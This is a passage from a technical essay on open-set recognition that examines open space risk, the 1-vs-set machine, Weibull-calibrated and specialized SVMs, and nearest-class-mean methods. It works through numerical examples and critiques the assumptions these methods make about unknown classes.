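
Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x as a dog and 0 where it does not. S_o is a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and O is the open space inside it that the classifier labels positive. The numerator is the volume of O, and the denominator is the volume of everything the classifier accepts within the ball. Without the ball, both volumes would be infinite for a half-space, so the ratio would have no meaning. Using volume rests on the principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them.

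Suppose each input is a single number, the training dogs lie between 2 and 3, and the classifier accepts everything above 1. Let the "ball" be the interval from −10 to 10, and count a point as open if it is more than one unit from the nearest dog. Within the ball, the classifier accepts the interval from 1 to 10, which has length 9. The part from 4 to 10 is open, so the risk is 6/9, or 67%. If the classifier instead accepts only inputs between 1 and 4, the risk is zero.

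Even with the same classifier and data, the risk depends on where open space begins and how wide the interval is, and the definition specifies neither. If open space begins two units from the dogs, the first classifier's risk falls to 5/9, or 56%. If it again begins at one unit but the interval runs from −100 to 100, the risk rises to 96/99, or 97%.

The boundary of open space is hard to define exactly. Scheirer and colleagues consider defining open space as everything outside the true region of the class, but anyone who knew that region would already have solved the recognition problem. They observe that an oracle for open space would yield a weak recogniser without any training examples, since whatever is not open must belong to some known class. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes open space as the region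 outside the support of the training samples. This connects open space to support estimation, but someone still has to decide how far the support extends beyond the samples.

### Open set risk

A low open space risk is easy to achieve. A classifier that accepts only a tiny ball around one training dog has a risk of zero, but it misses nearly every other dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add the error on the training data and define open-set recognition as the search for the function f that minimises the sum, which they call the open set risk:

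R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f(V̂ ∪ K̂))

| Term | Meaning | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| V̂ | Training examples of the positive class | Nothing, once the data are in hand |
| K̂ | Training examples of other known classes, used as negatives | How many classes to include |
| f ∈ H | The recognition function, chosen from an allowed set H; f(x) > 0 means acceptance | Which set, for example half-spaces or slabs |
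| R_O | Open space risk | Its formula and the extent of open space |
| R_E | Empirical risk, the error on the training data | How to measure the error |
| λ_r | The weight on empirical risk | Its value |

The definition also includes a universe U of unknown classes and requires a test with openness above zero. U does not appear in the sum the learner minimises, so the learner can compute that sum without knowing anything about the unknown classes. Open space risk is used in place of the errors those classes would cause.

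The weight λ_r applies to the training error. A very large λ_r gives the ordinary classifier, which minimises only that error, while a value near zero allows the tiny ball. For R_E, Scheirer and colleagues prefer the inverse of the F-measure. They also allow hard limits on the training errors. In face verification, for instance, an operator might cap the rate at which the system accepts the wrong person, although a strict cap may rule out every function in H.

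They present the ratio of volumes as only one possible formula for R_O. Others could account for how common each class is or how serious each mistake would be, but they would require assumptions about classes nobody has examples of. The definition also covers only one positive class at a time. Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe handling several classes by training a separate classifier for each known class against all the others and labelling an input unknown if every classifier rejects it.

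### The risk of a half-space

To compute the risk of a linear classifier, Scheirer and colleagues define open space as the shell between two balls with the same centre. The inner ball, of radius r_y, contains the training data, and the outer ball has a much larger radius r_o. They call the risk computed this way shell-modeled risk.

Suppose that the classifier's plane passes through the common centre, with the positive examples on its upper side. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is a constant times its radius to the power d, and the plane cuts each ball in half. The classifier therefore accepts ½cr_o^d in the large ball, of which ½cr_y^d lies inside the small one and is not open. The open share of the accepted volume is

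(½cr_o^d − ½cr_y^d) / ½cr_o^d = 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d.

In two dimensions, the accepted regions are half-discs with areas ½πr_o² and ½πr_y². The risk is 1 − ¼, or 75%, if the outer radius is twice the inner one, and 99% if it is ten times as large. As r_o grows, the risk approaches 100%, and it does so faster in higher dimensions.

This formula does not depend on the direction of the plane, so every half-space whose plane passes through the centre has the same risk. The formula is therefore grounds for rejecting half-spaces in general, but not for choosing between them. Lowering the risk requires a different kind of region.

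### Why a slab

The simplest change to a half-space is to add a second, parallel plane and accept only the inputs between the two, a region called a slab. Scheirer and colleagues cite a result by Lévy and Pellegrino that the share of a ball filled by a slab of fixed thickness approaches zero as the ball grows. They conclude that the slab's shell-modeled risk is zero.

This conclusion relies on a different ratio. The half-space formula divides the accepted open space by everything the classifier accepts, whereas the slab result divides it by the whole ball. Both ratios are easy to compute in two dimensions. Let the inner radius be 1 and the strip be 0.5 wide, with one edge through the centre.

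| Accepted region | Outer radius | Open share of the accepted area | Accepted open area as a share of the outer disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 10 | 99% | 49.5% |
| Strip | 10 | 90% | 2.9% |
| Half-plane | 100 | 99.99% | 50% |
| Strip | 100 | 99% | 0.3% |

The strip's risk also approaches 1 under the original definition, because the strip extends without limit along its two edges. The strip does label far less of the disc as positive, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. But the argument for the slab holds only if risk is measured as a share of the whole ball, and open space risk is defined by a different ratio.

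Even with the more favourable ratio, all thin slabs have a risk near zero in a large enough ball, so the learner cannot use this risk to choose among them. Scheirer and colleagues therefore use the thickness of the slab instead.

### The 1-vs-set machine

The 1-vs-set machine is named for one class of interest and the set of known classes in the training data. Training starts with an ordinary linear SVM, either binary or one-class, which fixes the direction w and gives every training example a score. Both planes of the slab are perpendicular to w, so the rest of the procedure only has to choose the scores at which to place the near plane, A, and the far plane, Ω.

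The initial slab just contains the positive training examples, with A at the lowest of their scores and Ω at the highest. The machine then moves the planes from one training score to another in search of a lower total risk. The open space risk for a slab is

(δ_Ω − δ_A)/δ⁺ + δ⁺/(δ_Ω − δ_A) + p_A ω_A + p_Ω ω_Ω.

Here δ_A and δ_Ω are the positions of the planes, and δ⁺ is the width needed to contain all the positive examples. The first term penalises overgeneralisation by growing as the slab becomes wider than the data, and the second penalises overspecialisation by growing as the slab becomes narrower. If t is the ratio of the slab's width to the data's width, the two terms add up to t + 1/t, which has its minimum of 2 at t = 1 and rises to 2.5 if the slab is twice or half as wide as the data. These terms alone would therefore leave the initial slab as it is. The last two terms let the user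 put extra weight on ω_A and ω_Ω, the spaces next to the planes.

The machine adds the training error to this risk, with λ_r = 1 in all the experiments. Suppose the SVM gives nine training dogs scores between 1 and 2, a tenth dog a score of 2.5, and ten training birds scores between 2 and 2.5. The initial slab accepts all ten dogs and all ten birds, for an F-measure of 0.67. If we take the inverse F-measure to be 1/F and ignore the last two terms of the risk, the width terms add up to 2 and the inverse F-measure is 1.5, for a total of 3.5. Moving the far plane in to 2 excludes one dog and all ten birds. The width terms rise to 2.17 and the inverse F-measure falls to 1.06, for a total of 3.22, so the narrower slab is better.

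Scheirer and colleagues call this search greedy, which usually means that each step must lower the total. In the example, such a search would stop immediately, because the first step inward, to the highest-scoring bird, excludes the tenth dog but no birds and raises the total to about 3.6. To reach the better slab, the search must consider scores beyond the next one, or the terms in ω_A and ω_Ω must offset that increase.

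After the search, each plane is located at the score of a training example. A refinement step then shifts the planes by amounts that depend on two user-set "pressures", p_A and p_Ω. If another training score lies beyond the plane, the shift also depends on the gap between the two scores. If none does, as often happens at the far plane, the machine moves the plane outward by the pressure times δ⁺.

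In the experiments, the default pressures are 1.6 for the near plane and 4 for the far one. When the far plane is at the highest training score, it moves outward by four times the width of the positive data. If the slab starts as wide as the data, it becomes at least five times as wide, and t + 1/t rises from 2 to at least 5.2. The refinement thus loses much of the tightness the search was meant to achieve. The slab is still narrower than a half-space, whose far plane is in effect at infinity.

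Scheirer and colleagues let the user set the pressures because, in their view, only the user can predict how open the problem will be. They report that changing either pressure changed the F-measure on the 88-class test, and that moving the far plane slightly too far out could lower it. They give no procedure for choosing the pressures from training data. They used the same test to study the pressures and to compare the methods, so the default pressures may suit that test better than others.

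To classify a new input, the machine computes its score and accepts it if the score lies between the two planes. This takes almost no more computation than a linear SVM. Training was slower in practice. According to the project page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where part of the group worked, the first version of the code would have taken weeks in a later comparison, so the group wrote a faster one.

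### Recognising objects from two image collections

For the main experiments, Scheirer and colleagues took all training images and the positive test images from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs. The negative test images came from another collection, ImageNet. They built two "open universes" from randomly selected classes and used each class as the positive class five times, drawing new random samples each time.

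| | 88 classes | 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 70 | 30 |
| Negative training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Positive test images | 30 | 30 |
| Negative test images | 435 | 6,330 |
| F-measure of accepting everything | 12% | 0.9% |

They ran every experiment with two descriptions of the images, the vector of 3,780 numbers for edge directions and a 59-bin histogram of local texture. Each pair of classifiers was given the same images in each trial, so a paired t-test could be used to check whether the average difference in F-measure was larger than chance would explain.

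The binary and one-class versions of the 1-vs-set machine had significantly higher F-measures than the other classifiers with a linear kernel in all but one comparison. The binary version also beat the SVMs with a Gaussian kernel in all but one comparison. This is consistent evidence that a second plane helps a linear SVM. The significance levels deserve some caution, because a t-test assumes independent trials and these trials reuse many of the same images and classes.

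The comparisons with one-class and Gaussian-kernel SVMs are less informative, because Scheirer and colleagues left both at their software's default settings. The one-class SVM's default was ν = 0.5, which allows it to reject up to half of its training images. For the Gaussian kernel, the default width c was the number of features. If all 3,780 features lie between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two images is at most 3,780, so their similarity never falls below e⁻¹, or 0.37. Such a wide kernel hardly distinguishes near images from distant ones. Tuned versions might have done better, though tuning on the test classes would have defeated the purpose of an open-set test.

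The positive test images come from the same collection as the training images, but the negatives come from a different one, so a classifier can improve its results by rejecting anything that does not look like a Caltech photograph. Every method in the comparison could benefit from this, but it may favour a method that accepts a narrower range of scores.

Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that the F-measures look low beside published closed-set results and attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since the classifiers saw only about 5% of the classes in training. They plot F-measures for the 25 classes on which the binary 1-vs-set machine did best, and it beat the binary linear SVM on all of them. Selecting a method's best classes tends to overstate its performance, so the tests over all classes are better evidence. The one-class version did better than the binary version on 27 of the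 88 classes, which suggests that the negative examples did not always help.

A further experiment reduced the number of negative classes in training from 30 to 3 while keeping the test at 30 positive and 435 negative images. The F-measures of all three binary classifiers fell. Because the mix of test images stayed the same, the decline reflects worse decisions. At 82% openness, the highest in the experiment, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the Gaussian-kernel SVM.

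How much these savings matter depends on how many decisions they cover. One pass through the 88 classes involves 88 × 435 = 38,280 negative images, and the saving of 8,129 over the linear SVM is 21% of them. If the counts cover five passes, as in the main experiments, the saving is about 4%.

Later comparisons do not show how well the 1-vs-set machine could perform with better settings. *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition* (Geng and Chen, 2018) used it as a baseline with its default settings but tuned the parameters of the other SVM-based methods.

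### Verifying faces

The second set of experiments used *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a collection of photographs of people taken in uncontrolled conditions. Scheirer and colleagues selected the 12 people with at least 50 images each and trained a binary 1-vs-set machine and a binary linear SVM for each person. They tested with 14 new images per person. The first test was closed, with only the 12 known people. Four more tests added up to 82 impostors without changing the training data. They described each face with either 3,776 texture features or 86,400 Gabor features, which record edges at several scales and orientations.

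In the closed test, both methods had high and similar F-measures. As impostors were added, the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher than the other method, and the difference was significant in every open test. A closed test therefore could not have shown which method handles impostors better.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the F-measure depends on the proportion of negatives. Each known person has 14 positive images in both the closed test and the most open one, but the number of negatives rises from 154 to 1,302. Consider two classifiers that both accept 90% of the positives, one with a false positive rate of 1% and the other with a rate of 0.5%. Their F-measures are 90% and 92% in the closed test, but 64% and 76% in the most open test, even though their error rates have not changed. Part of the widening gap in the face experiment may therefore come from the growing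 number of negatives rather than from unknown people being harder to reject. Reporting false positive rates separately for known and unknown people would show how much.

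## Classifiers that accept only a bounded region around the training data

The slab of the 1-vs-set machine is unbounded, although the share of a ball that it fills approaches zero as the ball grows. Moving from a training dog x in any direction v at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, because w·(x + tv) = w·x for every t. The machine therefore labels some inputs "dog" at any distance from the data. With 3,780 features, the slab is bounded in one direction and unbounded in the 3,779 perpendicular directions. Geng and Chen conclude that the open space risk remains, since the slab still occupies infinite space. Geng and colleagues make the same objection to a later slab method, Cevikalp's best fitting hyperplane classifier.

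### Compact abating probability

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, proposed a repair that makes distance from the training data decisive. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, credits their work with this definition of open space:

O = S_o − ⋃ᵢ B_r(xᵢ)

Here B_r(xᵢ) is the ball of radius r around the training point xᵢ, and S_o is the large outer ball. Open space is the part of S_o outside all the small balls. Given r, this definition determines which points are open.

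A compact abating probability (CAP) model gives each input a probability of belonging to the class, and this probability falls to zero as the input moves away from the known data. A Gaussian function only approaches zero, but treating values below a threshold as zero has the same effect.

Thresholding such a model limits open space risk. Let s be the distance from an input to the nearest training dog, and suppose the model's probability is never higher than A(s), a function that decreases towards zero. If the acceptance threshold τ is above A(r), any accepted input has A(s) ≥ τ > A(r), so s is less than r. The input therefore lies inside one of the small balls, and the classifier accepts no open space. If A(s) = exp(−s²) and r = 1, then A(r) is about 0.37. A threshold of 0.4 accepts nothing farther than 0.96 from a training dog. A threshold of 0.1 can accept inputs up to 1.52 away, which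 allows some open space risk but keeps the region finite.

This works only if the probability falls below the threshold far from the training data. If it dropped from 90% near the training examples of dogs to 50% far away and then levelled off, a classifier with a threshold of 40% would accept every input.

### When a Gaussian-kernel SVM accepts a bounded region

Because the Gaussian kernel falls to zero with distance, we might expect every SVM that uses it to accept only a bounded region. Mendes Júnior and colleagues show that this depends on the offset b. The score of a two-class SVM is

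f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

Far from all the support vectors, every kernel term approaches zero and the score approaches the bias term b. The classifier therefore rejects all sufficiently distant inputs if b is negative and accepts them all if b is positive. The second case is worse than a slab because the accepted region is unbounded in every direction.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues state that the accepted region is bounded if and only if b is negative. Their proof covers positive and negative offsets, but at b = 0 the outcome depends on the training data, as they acknowledge when they discuss SVMs without an offset. For example, with one dog at 0 and birds at −1 and 1, the nearest support vector to any distant input is a bird, so its term dominates and the region accepted as dog is bounded. Swapping the labels makes that region unbounded.

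We can also work out how far the region may extend when b is negative. Let A be the total weight on the positive support vectors, and s the distance to the nearest of them. The negative support vectors can only lower the score, so an accepted input must satisfy A·exp(−s²/c) ≥ |b|, which gives

s ≤ √(c · ln(A/|b|)).

The one-class SVM always passes the test, which becomes ρ > 0 because −ρ takes the place of b. Every support vector lies on the plane or on the rejected side of it, so ρ is at least the score of any support vector. That score is positive because it is a sum of kernel terms with positive weights. The weights sum to 1, so the limit on distance is √(c · ln(1/ρ)). In the earlier example with training points 0, 1 and 4, where c = 1 and ρ = 0.406, every accepted input lies within 0.95 of a training point.

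Mendes Júnior and colleagues counted how often two-class SVMs had a negative offset b on 22 datasets. When they trained each known class against all the others, an average of 98.5% of the classifiers had a negative offset, with a low of 93% on one dataset. When they trained classes against each other in pairs, the average was 50.3%. An average near 50% is expected for pairs, since swapping the positive and negative class reverses the sign of b.

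Their informal explanation for the first figure is that negatives drawn from several classes tend to surround the positives and close off the accepted region. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which a ring-shaped class surrounds two compact ones. The classifiers for the two inner classes have negative offsets, while the classifier for the ring, which no other class surrounds, has a positive offset and accepts everything far from the data.

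A rate of 98.5% is less reassuring for a system with many classes, because a single positive offset leaves the system unbounded. If the offsets were independent, a system with 12 known classes would have about a 17% chance of containing at least one positive offset.

### The Weibull-calibrated SVM

One way to guarantee a bounded region for several classes is to train a one-class SVM on each and call an input unknown if none of the SVMs accepts it. Pritsos and Stamatatos did this to identify document genres. The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM) of Scheirer, Jain and Boult starts the same way, but then also uses examples from the other known classes.

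For each known class, the W-SVM first scores an input with a one-class SVM. If the score is too low, the input cannot receive that class's label. Otherwise, the input goes to a two-class SVM that separates the class from the other known classes, and the W-SVM uses extreme value theory to convert this second score into a probability. Both SVMs use a Gaussian kernel.

Extreme value theory describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. Under fairly general conditions, these extremes follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the rest of the sample. The Weibull family applies to the smallest values of a quantity with a lower limit. Extreme value theory suits a classifier because the difficult decisions concern inputs near the class boundary. The training dogs with the lowest scores are the extremes of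 their class, and they provide more information about where it ends than typical dogs far inside the boundary.

The W-SVM fits a Weibull distribution to the lowest scores among the positive training examples. If we place its lower limit at zero, the probability that an input with score z > 0 belongs to the class is

P(inclusion) = 1 − exp(−(z/λ)^κ),

where the fit determines the scale λ and the shape κ. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 2, scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give probabilities of 4%, 63% and 98%. A reversed Weibull distribution, fitted to the highest scores among the negative examples, gives the probability that the input does not belong to the other known classes. The W-SVM multiplies the two probabilities, picks the class with the highest product, and answers "unknown" if that product falls below a second threshold. The advice to set a threshold at half the openness concerns this last step.

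As Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out, the one-class gate, rather than the extreme value fits, bounds the region that the W-SVM accepts. *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) introduced a related method, the P_I-SVM, which uses the inclusion probability alone. If the two-class SVM has an offset of 0.3, every distant input scores about 0.3, and the Weibull distribution above gives it an inclusion probability of 30%. With a threshold of 20%, the classifier accepts all of these inputs. Mendes Júnior and colleagues state that, in general, the P_I-SVM can accept an unbounded region when the offset lies within the range of scores used for the fit.

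The Extreme Value Machine (Rudd, Scheirer and colleagues, 2015) applies extreme value theory without an SVM. It fits a Weibull distribution around each training example, based on how that example is separated from the other classes, and keeps a smaller set of these distributions to represent each class. An input's membership score falls with distance from the examples, so the method produces a bounded region.

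Scheirer, Jain and Boult report that CAP models improved open-set recognition for several algorithms, but accounts conflict on whether the W-SVM or the P_I-SVM is more accurate. The project page at UCCS describes the W-SVM as generally more accurate, though it requires more computation. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) ranks the P_I-SVM higher on accuracy but notes that it does not always confine open space risk.

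### Forcing the offset below zero

Mendes Júnior and colleagues also turned their condition on b into a training method, the Specialized Support Vector Machine (SSVM). It adds one term to the usual objective:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + λb.

The constraints stay the same. C is the usual penalty on slack, and λ is now the weight on the offset, so a larger λ pushes b down. The offset term changes only one condition in the dual problem. In the SSVM, the weights on the positive examples must add up to λ more than the weights on the negative examples, whereas in an ordinary SVM the two totals must be equal.

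No weight can exceed C, so λ can be at most C times the number of positive examples. At that limit, every positive example has weight C and every negative example has weight zero. The score becomes a sum of equal bumps, one over each dog, as in the one-class SVM at ν = 1, and the birds and frogs no longer affect its shape. Increasing λ therefore moves the method from an ordinary two-class SVM towards a one-class density estimate.

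Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian kernel and C of at least 1, some λ below this limit makes the offset b negative. They choose λ on validation data and discard any setting that gives a non-negative b. They have not proved that a setting that gives a negative b on part of the training data will still do so when they retrain on all of it. If it didn't, they would retrain with a larger λ, but they never needed to.

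The SSVM was compared with eight other methods by training on 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes of each dataset and testing with the remaining classes as unknowns. Each setting was repeated with ten random choices of known classes, and every method received the same samples. One measure was the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known inputs and the accuracy on unknown inputs, which is zero for a classifier that rejects everything. The SSVM ranked first on most measures, with the P_I-SVM and the Extreme Value Machine close behind.

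This is weak evidence that bounding the region itself helps. The P_I-SVM doesn't guarantee a bounded region, yet it performed close to the best. Nearly all the ordinary one-against-all SVMs already had negative offsets, and therefore bounded regions, so the guarantee could have made a difference in only a few cases. Any advantage of the SSVM over the ordinary SVM may come from λ shrinking regions that were already bounded. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the features also came from networks trained on all ten classes, including those later treated as unknown.

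### Sums of abating functions and nearest class means

Other classifiers can also accept only a bounded region. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) studied systems that reject unknown inputs, have people label them, and then add the new classes. Retraining an SVM for every new class is slow, so they looked for simpler functions that can limit open space risk with a threshold.

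A sum of compact abating probability (CAP) models with non-negative weights can also exclude all open space. Suppose each model j has a weight cⱼ and gives a probability of at most Aⱼ(s) at distance s from the training data, where Aⱼ(s) decreases as s grows. Beyond distance r, the sum is at most Σⱼ cⱼAⱼ(r), so a threshold above this value rejects every input there. The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel is such a sum because its weights are positive. The two-class SVM is not, because it has an offset and some of its weights are negative, so it needs a separate condition.

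A nearest-class-mean classifier represents each class by the average of its training examples and assigns an input to the class with the closest average. The usual way to turn these distances into probabilities is the softmax, which divides exp(−½ × squared distance) for each class by the sum over all known classes. The probability of the closest class does not fall as an input moves far away from the training data. With class means at 0 and 2 on a line, an input at 3 has a 98% probability of belonging to the second class, and an input at 10 has a probability above 99.9999%.

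Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier method does not divide by a sum over the known classes. Apart from a positive constant, its score for class i is

1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖/τ,

where μᵢ is the class mean, W is a learned linear transformation and τ is now a distance. The method assigns the input to the nearest mean and rejects it if even that mean is τ or more away. To add a class, it only has to compute one more average.

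Bendale and Boult prove a second theorem, that limiting open space risk in the transformed space also limits it in the original space. This holds if the transformation W keeps all the dimensions, because it then multiplies every volume by the same factor. But W usually reduces the number of dimensions, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the inputs have two features, the only training dog is at (2, 0), and the projection keeps just the first feature. A classifier that accepts everything within one unit of 2 after the projection also accepts (2, 1000). Its region in the original space is an endless strip, like that of the 1-vs-set machine.

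The theorem is still formally correct because it defines the transformed open space as the image of all the original open space. If the outer ball is large enough to contain (2, 1000), that point is open, and it projects onto the dog. The dog's position then counts as open space, so a classifier with zero risk by this definition could accept almost nothing. Bendale and Boult do warn that a non-zero risk may grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

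They tested the method on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2010 competition. In the largest test, the system learned W from 200 classes, added 300 more one by one, and then classified images from those 500 known classes and 500 unknown ones. They report an improvement of almost 74% over the ordinary nearest-class-mean classifier. Much of this gain comes from having a way to reject, since the ordinary classifier gets every unknown image wrong. In a smaller test with 100 unknown classes, which gives a fairer comparison, a threshold on the softmax probabilities did little better than no rejection, and the distance threshold did much better than both.

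Bendale and Boult chose the threshold τ for these experiments by withholding some training classes and finding the value that best separated them from the rest. This value does not guarantee zero open space risk, and they caution that at a zero-risk threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) applies the CAP idea to neural networks with a method called OpenMax.

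### What a bounded region can still contain

An image classifier can accept only a bounded region and still reject nothing. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so all possible images of a given size lie in a box. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) extends this to neural networks. If the inputs are bounded and the network combines a finite number of bounded functions, every feature vector it can produce also lies in some box. Any closed-set classifier can be given a rule that rejects vectors outside that box. The rule bounds the classifier's open space risk, as the theorem requires, but no input can produce a vector outside the box, so the classifier's decisions don't change.

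The same reasoning weakens the objection to the slab. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, no image in the slab can be arbitrarily far from the training data. For images, the size of the accepted region matters relative to the space that images can occupy.

A Gaussian-kernel SVM with a negative offset may not exclude any images either. At the default kernel width in Scheirer and colleagues' object experiments, c was 3,780. If the total positive weight is 100 times |b|, the limit derived above allows accepted inputs up to 132 units from the nearest positive support vector, while the largest possible distance between two images in that feature space is √3,780, or about 61. The actual region may be much smaller than the limit, but a negative b alone does not guarantee that the SVM rejects any image.

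A smaller region can still contain unknown classes. Suppose the training dogs lie at 2 and 3 on a line, r is 1, and wolves, absent from training, lie at 2.5. The wolves are not in open space, so a classifier that accepts them all can have an open space risk of zero. Reducing r to 0.4 would put the wolves in open space, but it would also put any new dog at 2.5 there.

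## What each approach assumes about unknown classes

Neither the one-class SVM nor open-set recognition models unknown classes, but both depend on assumptions about them, because rejecting part of the input space helps only if unknown inputs tend to fall there. Training data from known classes can't show whether they do. For example, if the training classes are dogs, frogs and birds, wolves may lie among the dogs or far from them, and more examples of the training classes won't show which.

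### Novel inputs around the origin

Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that separating the data from the origin amounts to assuming that novel examples lie around the origin. With the linear kernel, the origin is a point in the input space. If the features are pixel brightnesses and 0 means black, it is a black image. When a linear one-class SVM with ρ > 0 accepts a picture x, it also accepts every brighter copy tx with t > 1, since w·(tx) = t(w·x) is larger. It rejects any copy that is dim enough. If the same pictures are stored as negatives, so that 0 means white, the origin is a white image and the method rejects copies that are pale enough, even though the choice of convention has nothing to do with what the pictures show.

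With the Gaussian kernel, every mapped input lies at a distance of exactly 1 from the origin, so mapped inputs differ only in direction. An input far from all the training data has a kernel value near zero with each training point, so its image in feature space is almost at right angles to theirs, and therefore to w. Its score is close to 0, which is also the score of the origin, so the origin represents all distant inputs, whichever side of the training data they lie on. In the earlier example, with training points 0, 1 and 4 and a threshold of 0.406, an input at 8 scores less than a millionth, and an input at 2.5, in the gap between two training points, scores 0.075.

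The method then assumes that novel inputs resemble none of the training data, as measured by the kernel. This assumption fails for a wolf that looks like a dog in the training data. It also fails if the kernel is too wide. At the default width in Scheirer and colleagues' object experiments, with features between 0 and 1, every score is at least 0.37, so no image counts as "around the origin".

Separating the data from the origin is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the novelties. With a Gaussian kernel, the origin favours no place in input space, because shifting or rotating all the inputs leaves the distances between them unchanged. Someone who has examples of likely novelties could instead separate the data from the average of those examples in feature space, but would no longer be learning from a single class.

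### An even spread of novel inputs

The minimum-volume set, which the one-class SVM approximates, corresponds to a more specific assumption. Suppose each input comes either from the known distribution, with density h, or from an alternative with density q. A test accepts some inputs as known and rejects the rest, and its power is the share of the alternative's inputs that it rejects. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for a given false-alarm rate accepts x where h(x)/q(x) exceeds some level.

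If unknown inputs are uniformly distributed over a box of volume V, then q = 1/V and the ratio h(x)/q(x) is V·h(x), so the best test accepts inputs where h is high. A region G inside the box accepts a share μ(G)/V of the unknown inputs, so its power is 1 − μ(G)/V. Among regions that hold 95% of the known inputs, the smallest, called the minimum-volume set, therefore has the greatest power. For example, if known inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the box runs from −10 to 10, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has a power of 80%. The interval from −1.645 to 10 also holds 95% of the known inputs, but its power is 42%.

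If the unknown inputs are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the minimum-volume set accepts all of them. The best test for this case rejects inputs from −1 to −0.90 and from 0.90 to 1, and catches about 10% of the unknown inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Detection is difficult here mostly because the known and unknown distributions overlap, which no choice of region can change.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel gave the link to a background distribution a formal statement in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). Mix real training data with artificial inputs from a reference distribution μ, such as the uniform one, so that real data make up a share s = 1/(1 + τ) of the total. Let h be the density of the real data relative to μ. The probability that an input x from the mixture is real is

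s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s) = h(x) / (h(x) + τ).

This exceeds one half exactly where h(x) > τ. The best classifier for telling real data from the artificial background therefore accepts the region where the density is above τ, so estimating that region becomes an ordinary two-class problem. For example, to find the region where h is above ¼, we would make 80% of the mixture real. The result justifies the common practice of generating artificial negatives, but it also shows that the practice depends on an assumption, because someone has to choose where the negatives come from.

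Real unknown classes do not resemble a uniform distribution. An image drawn uniformly from all possible images has an independent random brightness at every pixel, so it looks like television static. A test with the greatest power against static may have little power against pictures of raccoons, which share fur, eyes and grass with pictures of dogs.

A worst-case argument defends the uniform alternative better than a claim that it is realistic. If we know only that the unknown density q never exceeds some limit M, a region G accepts at most a share M·μ(G) of the unknown inputs. The minimum-volume set makes this bound as small as possible. With M = 0.1, twice the uniform density on the interval from −10 to 10, the interval of length 3.92 accepts at most 39% of the unknown inputs. Once M reaches about 0.26, all of them can fit inside the region, and the bound is uninformative. The argument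 therefore requires a limit on how tightly an unknown class can cluster.

No method can guarantee that it will detect unknown classes without assuming some limit on what they can be. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite a result that no test can distinguish a given distribution from an unspecified alternative better than chance. For example, any region of inputs that a detector accepts and that includes most dogs could also contain an entire unknown class.

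### Equal labels in open space

Open-set recognition starts from the principle of indifference. Scheirer and colleagues use it to treat all labels, known and unknown, as equally likely at any point far from the known data. They contrast this with the ordinary SVM, which in effect labels a point by the nearest known data, however distant.

If all labels are equally probable at a distant point, the probability of each known label depends on how we count the unknown ones. The face experiment had 12 known people and 82 impostors. Each known person has a probability of 1 in 13 if "unknown" is a single label, or 1 in 94 if each impostor has a separate label. Scheirer and colleagues' formal set-up allows infinitely many classes, in which case the labels cannot all be equally probable.

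The exact probability usually doesn't affect the decision to reject, since nobody should label the face as that person at either 1 in 13 or 1 in 94. But with one known class, "dog", and one label for everything else, the probability is one half. Indifference alone then gives no reason to prefer "unknown" to "dog", so rejecting has to be justified by the consequences of a wrong label or by knowing that there are many other classes.

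Assuming that labels are equally likely at each point is not enough to justify measuring risk as a ratio of volumes. The number of mistakes a classifier makes in a region depends on how many inputs fall there, so measuring risk by volume also assumes that inputs are evenly spread. Scheirer and colleagues' assumption about where inputs fall is therefore close to the uniform alternative behind the minimum-volume set. Both approaches count each unit of accepted volume equally, except that open space risk does not penalise volume close to the training data.

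### Unknown classes far from the known data

Rejecting inputs far from the training dogs will catch unknown classes, such as wolves and raccoons, only if inputs from those classes lie far from the dogs. This assumption is easy to confuse with the claim that an input far from every training dog is not a dog, which Scheirer and colleagues express as a limit on how far from known data a sample with a given label can be. A large and varied sample of dogs makes that claim plausible, although a hairless dog photographed from above could still be an exception. Even if the claim holds, wolves and raccoons could lie close to the training dogs.

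The assumption that unknown classes look different from known ones is least reliable where mistakes matter most. A user may most want to tell dogs apart from the classes that look like dogs. In face verification, an impostor may try to look like the enrolled person, and the assumption fails if the impostor succeeds.

Open-set recognition can still be worthwhile if only some unknown classes lie far from the known ones. A classifier that rejects raccoons and accepts wolves is better than one that accepts both. Distance also depends on the features used to describe the image. Wolves and dogs may be close together in one feature space and far apart in another, so if the assumption of distance fails, that can be a reason to change the features rather than the classifier. The assumption therefore concerns both the features and the unknown classes, and someone who has never seen those classes cannot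 check it.

### Known negatives as a guide to the boundary

Open-set recognition also relies on the premise that known negatives, such as the frogs and birds, help to place the boundary against unknown ones.

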